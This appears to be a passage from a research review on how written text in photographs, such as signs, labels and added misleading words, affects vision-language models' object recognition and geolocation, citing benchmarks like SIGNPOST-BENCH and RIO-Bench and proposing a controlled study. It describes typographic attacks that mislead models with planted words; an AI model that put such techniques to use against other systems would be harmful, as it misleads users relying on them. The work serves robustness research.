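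Familiarity with a language seems to matter too. *Neural Correlates of Task-Irrelevant First and Second Language Emotion Words* used a version of the Stroop task with emotion words and faces. Conflicting Chinese words interfered more than English ones for people whose dominant language was Chinese. But *The role of inhibitory control in garden-path sentence processing* (2024) describes an earlier study in which English words interfered about equally for proficient and less proficient Chinese–English bilinguals.

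*The effect of script similarity on executive control in bilinguals* compared Stroop interference between groups whose first languages use different scripts. Arabic–English bilinguals showed less interference than Polish–English bilinguals when the words were in their first language, but the groups did not differ when the words were in English. The effect of script is therefore hard to separate from that of experience with each language. Comparing English and Khmer signs would raise the same problem, because models are trained on far more English.

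### Foreign signs as evidence of place

In most tests where text conflicts with an image, the text's language doesn't affect the right answer. Language matters much more when the question is where a photograph was taken. The unrelated signs in *SIGNPOST-BENCH* were in a different language or script, so they could suggest a false location.

Replacing a shop sign in an English-speaking town with an unrelated Thai word could lead a model to place the town in Thailand. Li and colleagues measured whether estimates moved towards a false location only when the text was a conflicting place name, so their results don't show how often unrelated text drew estimates towards countries that use its language.

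For the other replacements, Li and colleagues told Gemini to match the original script where possible, which may have weakened the effect of the conflicting names. If Gemini wrote a Paris street name in Chinese characters on a sign in China, the name would point to France but the script would still point to China. This could be one reason models seldom followed the false names in the Baidu street views, although those scenes also contain many other clues that they are in China.

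Li and colleagues also grouped the photographs by how much the original text revealed about the location. In three quarters of them, the text suggested a language or cultural region without identifying a place, for instance through a local script or a common transit label. Removing this text lowered the average accuracy score from 47.3% to 38.4%. Removing text that could appear almost anywhere, such as a global brand name, lowered it from 45.3% to 41.0%. The larger loss in the first group fits the idea that models use a sign's language as evidence, but business names and other regional clues also contributed.

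Models can locate photographs more accurately when the visible text is in a foreign language than when it is in the local one. In *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), ten models estimated where photographs from South Korea were taken. They came within 20 kilometres for 34.43% of the photographs with Korean text, 41.95% of those with foreign text (mostly in Latin script), and 28.00% of those without text. The study interprets the difference between Korean and foreign text as a sign that models process some scripts better than others. But these were different photographs, and foreign-language signs may be more common in well-known tourist and business districts, which are easier to recognise. Separating the two explanations would require changing a sign's language but not its meaning within the same photograph.

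## Text in ordinary photographs

In most of the experiments on lettering, researchers added a word to a picture and chose its size, contrast and position. Ordinary photographs already contain text, such as shop signs, packaging, printed shirts, captions and date stamps. How much the results matter for these photographs depends on how large and readable the text usually is, and how often it contradicts the scene.

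### How much text photographs contain

For *COCO-Text*, Veit, Matera and colleagues (2016) had people and text-recognition software mark the text in 63,686 photographs of everyday scenes. The photographs come from COCO, a collection made for recognising objects, so nobody had selected them for their text. Half contained text, and those photographs averaged 5.46 pieces of it each, mostly single words. Traffic and sports scenes almost always contained text, while nature scenes with animals rarely did.

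Print made up 86.4% of the marked text and handwriting 4.6%, and the rest was borderline or of another kind. Handwritten notes like those in *SCAM* are therefore a small part of the text in everyday scenes.

People could read 60.3% of the marked text. The true share is probably lower, because the annotators tended to overlook text that was hard to read. When Veit and colleagues carefully checked 1,000 of the photographs, they found that the annotators had marked 84% of the legible text but only 39% of the illegible text. Correcting for this gives:

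legible share = (60.3 ÷ 0.84) ÷ (60.3 ÷ 0.84 + 39.7 ÷ 0.39) ≈ 41%

COCO's photographs are usually only 640 pixels wide or high, so people could probably read more of the text in a modern phone picture. Even so, much of the writing in ordinary photographs may be too small or blurred for its meaning to influence a model's answer.

Datasets made for reading tasks contain much more text. *TextOCR* (2021) averages 32.1 words per image, and HierText, introduced in *Towards End-to-End Unified Scene Text Detection and Layout Analysis* (2022), averages 103.8. A sign in such a picture appears among dozens of other words, whereas most experiments add a single word or line. Ordinary text is also less tidy than an overlay. Of the roughly 523,000 words in *TextOCR* with at least three characters, 150,000 are tilted by more than 20 degrees.

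According to the *Out-of-Vocabulary Challenge Report* (2022), words in the COCO-Text and TextOCR datasets are spread over the whole image. A test that puts its word in the centre therefore covers only some of the positions found in practice.

### Tested ranges and ordinary ranges

The best figures on text size come from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Zhang and colleagues measured the area of the text that answers each question and divided the questions into fifths by that area. The last column below converts the areas into font sizes for a five-letter word on a square image, assuming that each letter's width is 50% of the font size and its height is 70%.

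| Questions, by size of the text | Share of the image's area | Font size, as share of the image's side |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 0.05–0.16% | 1.7–3.0% |
| Second fifth | 0.16–0.28% | 3.0–4.0% |
| Middle fifth | 0.28–0.59% | 4.0–5.8% |
| Fourth fifth | 0.59–1.4% | 5.8–8.9% |
| Largest fifth | over 1.4% | over 8.9% |

Two related studies disagree about these sizes. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023) reports that 56% of the TextVQA answers cover less than 0.5% of the image's area, which fits the table. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* reports only 18% below the same threshold. The two studies may have drawn the boxes differently, for instance around one word or around a whole phrase. Both probably overstate the size of ordinary text, since people tend to ask about writing they have noticed.

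Lee and colleagues tested font sizes from 2% to 10% of the image's shorter side. According to the table, these cover most of the range found in ordinary photographs. Their overlays' success rate rose by 14 percentage points from the smallest size to the largest. Interpolating between the tested sizes gives a rise of about 8 points across the middle three fifths of the TextVQA answers, ranked by text size, and less than 2 points across the middle fifth.

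Opacity is a more extreme case. In the same study, raising it from 5% to 95% increased the success rate by 22 points, more than any change in size or position did. But text that was physically in the photographed scene, such as a painted shop sign, is almost always opaque, so opacity matters mainly for watermarks and some captions. Ranking properties by their effect across the full tested range would put opacity first, even though it makes almost no difference in street scenes.

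Text contrast varies in ordinary scenes because labels fade and signs stand in shadow. COCO-Text records whether people could read each word but not the word's contrast with its background, so it can't show which part of the contrast curves applies to ordinary photographs.

Size could matter more than the interpolation suggests when a model can barely read the words. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 65.8% of the TextVQA questions when the text filled less than 0.5% of the image, 72.8% when it filled 0.5% to 5%, and 69.2% when it filled more. These differences are much smaller than InstructBLIP's, so size within the ordinary range seems to matter less for a model that reads well.

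Small text also tends to appear in more crowded pictures. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 14.9 other pieces of text in the photographs where the answer text was smallest and 7.6 in those where it was largest. Comparing small and large text in unaltered photographs therefore mixes the effects of size and clutter.

### Why ordinary text usually helps

Takeshita, Shioyama and Uchida (2020), in *Label or Message*, distinguish labels, which describe the object they appear on, like "taxi" on a car, from messages, for which the object is only a surface, like the text of a poster. Labels help with recognition, particularly when the object is partly hidden. For example, the front of a bus may look like a train, but the word "school" on it suggests a bus because trains seldom carry that word.

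To see which words work as labels, they ran text-recognition software on 1.74 million photographs and counted how often each word lay inside the rectangle around each kind of object. For each word they then calculated the entropy, a measure of how widely it is spread over different objects:

H(word) = −Σ p(object | word) × log p(object | word)

The sum runs over all kinds of object, and p is the share of the word's appearances that were on that kind of object. A word found on only one kind of object has an entropy of zero. "Hotel" and "restaurant" had some of the lowest entropies because they were mostly on buildings. "Red" and "go" had the highest, so they are poor clues to what they are written on. The method sometimes assigns a word to the wrong object, because a sign behind a person can lie inside the person's rectangle.

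Takeshita and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a program had to recognize 28 kinds of building, such as bookshops and theatres. Its score rose from 60.3 when it used only the look of the building to 70.7 when it also used the writing in the photograph, even though the writing alone gave a score of only 28.4.

Models also learn from pictures in which the text is informative. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found text in 54.6% of the images in LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images used to train many encoders. About 60% of the captions for those images repeated at least one of the words in the image exactly. Reading the text helps an encoder match such images with their captions, which may be why it later follows a false label.

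*SIGNPOST-BENCH* tested 20 current chat models, and all of them located unedited photographs more accurately than the same photographs with up to three pieces of text removed. Removing the text lowered the average accuracy score by 9.40 points, from 47.1 to 37.7. The drop ranged from 4.7 points for Qwen3-VL-30B to 14.7 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Damage by the image editor is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, since edited versions with compatible text scored 6.7 points higher than those with the text removed. It could still explain some of the gap, because only the version without text was edited in this comparison. The gap also overstates the value of text in the average photograph, because Li and colleagues used only pictures with readable text and had a language model choose the most informative pieces to remove. Fewer than a quarter of the photographs in the two web collections they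 used passed their first check for text.

The benefit was largest when the original text named a place:

| Original text | Score with original text | Text removed | False place name | Loss from original to false | Loss from removed to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as a global brand | 45.25 | 41.01 | 33.95 | 25.0% | 17.2% |
| Regional, such as a local script | 47.32 | 38.44 | 30.09 | 36.4% | 21.7% |
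| Naming a place, such as a street sign | 59.65 | 45.36 | 34.51 | 42.2% | 23.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that photographs with more specific text are more vulnerable to conflicting replacements. But replacing a sign removes true information as well as adding false information. The last column, which I calculated from their scores, would isolate the effect of adding false information.

 It rises only from 17.2% to 23.9%, so most of the apparent increase in vulnerability comes from losing useful text.

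These scores also show what a rule of ignoring text would cost. Suppose a model that ignores text does as well as it does on photographs with the text removed. It would lose 9.4 points on each photograph with its original text and gain 7.8 on each one with a false place name. The rule would raise the average score only if more than about 55% of the photographs had false names:

9.4 ÷ (9.4 + 7.8) ≈ 55%

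### Questions that need the text and questions that don't

A model can use the text in a photograph to answer some questions and ignore it for others. RIO-Bench, the benchmark from *Read or Ignore?*, pairs a question about an object with a question about the writing for each of 3,166 photographs from TextVQA. Each question comes with the original photograph and versions that contain an added misleading word.

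The object question is "Which object is present in the image?", with four options. The three wrong options range from closely related to the right answer to quite different from it, and the word added to the image is always one of them. Software writes the word in one typeface, 24 to 32 pixels high, in one of eight colours and at a random place that covers none of the original text. On an image 1,000 pixels wide, the text height is about 2% to 3% of the width, towards the lower end of the TextVQA sizes.

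The questions about writing are the original ones from TextVQA. For each, the language model Llama 3 wrote a wrong answer of the same kind as the right one, such as "Go" for "Stop". The researchers placed the wrong answer away from the text containing the right one, because if the two were side by side, even people could be unsure which one the question meant.

They then trained each model in two ways, using 16,000 examples each time. One set contained only object questions with misleading words. The other was half object questions and half questions about the writing, again with misleading words. The table shows the models' accuracy before training, followed by their accuracy on questions about the writing after each kind of training:

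| Model | Object, original photograph | Object, misleading word | Writing, original photograph | Writing, after object-only training | Writing, after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 30.3% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 15.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 84.1% |
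| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 95.5% | 59.2% | 65.5% | 58.5% | 81.3% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1% | 51.3% | 72.3% | 35.4% | 68.9% |

Before training, the misleading word lowered accuracy on object questions by 20 to 41 points. Words closer in meaning to the right answer lowered it more. With the same answer options, Qwen2.5-VL scored 71.5% when the word was the most distant in meaning and 58.0% when it was the closest.

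In the first column, the models named the object correctly in 92% to 97% of the photographs, even though these photographs are full of writing, so the original text can have caused few mistakes. However, the test is lenient because the researchers did not choose the wrong options to match words already in the scene. A photograph of a shirt that reads "TIGER" would be a harder test if "tiger" were one of the options.

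Training only on object questions raised accuracy on those questions to between 95% and 99% when the image contained a misleading word, but it made every model worse at reading. The mixed training protected the models almost as well and preserved most or all of their reading ability. Prompting the models to focus on visual details worked less well. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on object questions with a misleading word from 65.9% to 76.1%, but lowered its accuracy on questions about the text from 84.6% to 71.4%.

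The trained models may have learned to rule out the option written on the picture rather than ignore it, because that option was always wrong in the training examples. After object-only training, Qwen2.5-VL chose the right object in 98.4% of the original photographs and in 99.7% of the photographs with the most closely related false word written on them. A model that ignored the word should not do better when it is there.

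That habit could make a model misidentify a correctly labelled bus. The high accuracy on the original photographs suggests that the habit did little harm there, but RIO-Bench has no condition in which software adds the true label. Such a condition would show whether a model rejects only false labels or all added text. The benchmark also can't show which properties of the lettering matter, because the researchers don't report the object results by size, colour or position.

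### Honest mismatches

Text can be a normal part of a scene, with no intent to mislead, and still not name what the picture shows. A reused jar may still have its old label, a shirt may read "TIGER", and a petrol station may have a sign reading "Shell". A website may also print the wrong caption under a photograph.

A model should treat the text differently in each of these cases. The jar's label is wrong about the contents. The text on the shirt doesn't describe its wearer. "Shell" correctly names a company, so it is misleading only if the model reads it as the name of an object. The caption describes the picture, and such descriptions are usually accurate, so a model needs good visual evidence to reject it.

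No published experiment appears to have compared these cases systematically, but counts by Takeshita and colleagues show that similar cases occur in ordinary photographs. "Orange" was the most common word on juice, "police" appeared 11 times on horses, and "book" on a poster was among the 40 most frequent word-object pairs. Posters, books, people and clothing carried the widest variety of words.

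Most of these words probably do no harm. If a user asks which animal is in the picture, the model is unlikely to answer "police", because that isn't an animal. The word "orange" on a carton is more likely to cause a wrong answer if the user asks which fruit is on the table.

Place names can mislead even when they are accurate. Li and colleagues give the example of a street scene in Holland, Michigan, where the signs may suggest the Netherlands while the surroundings look North American. Their data could show how common this is if someone counted the photographs that models locate better without the original text, then checked whether the estimates made with the text were near another place with the same name.

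Colour can also seem to contradict a word, as on the green "STOP" sign that Teker and colleagues generated. Their red "EXIT" sign would look normal in the United States, where red exit signs are common.

Watermarks and date stamps are another gap. Li and colleagues filtered them out, and COCO-Text has no separate category for them. A watermark seldom names an object, but it can suggest where a picture came from, as the Getty Images logo did in the tests with AI-generated images.

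### A study of several properties at once

The field most lacks a study that varies several properties of text together, in unedited photographs, with current models. The experiments on size, opacity and position changed one property at a time, mostly using overlaid text.

Researchers could avoid editing by changing the scene itself. They would put real labels on or near objects such as jars, boxes and doors, and photograph every combination of these properties:

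| Property | Versions |
|---|---|
| Letter height | small or large, at the 10th and 90th percentiles of ordinary labels |
| Contrast | fresh black ink or faded ink |
| Position | on the object or beside it |
| Lettering | printed or handwritten |
| Content | true, plausible but false, unrelated, or blank |

The first four properties give 16 combinations, and the four kinds of content raise that to 64. With 140 scenes, the study would need 8,960 photographs. Of these, 2,240 would have a plausible false label, half of them with small letters and half with large ones. If the photographs were independent, that would be just enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 20% to 25%. Comparing versions of the same scene should make the test more sensitive. Detecting an equally large interaction, such as a stronger effect of size when the ink is faded, would take about four times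 as many photographs.

Each model would answer an open question about the object, answer a question that requires the label, and transcribe the label. The blank label would show how often the model makes mistakes without text. The true label would show how much the text helps, and would reveal whether a model rejects whatever it reads. Transcription would distinguish words the model can't read from words it reads but doesn't follow. Because some models give different answers to the same input, the researchers should ask each question several times.

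A second part of the study would survey a random sample of photographs that people have given to chat models and agreed to share. Researchers would measure the same properties in these photographs and record how often the text is true, irrelevant or misleading. This survey should come first, because it would supply the letter heights and contrasts for the staged scenes. Researchers could also use it to weight the staged results by how common each combination is, so that a large effect from a rare kind of text would not dominate the estimate for everyday use.
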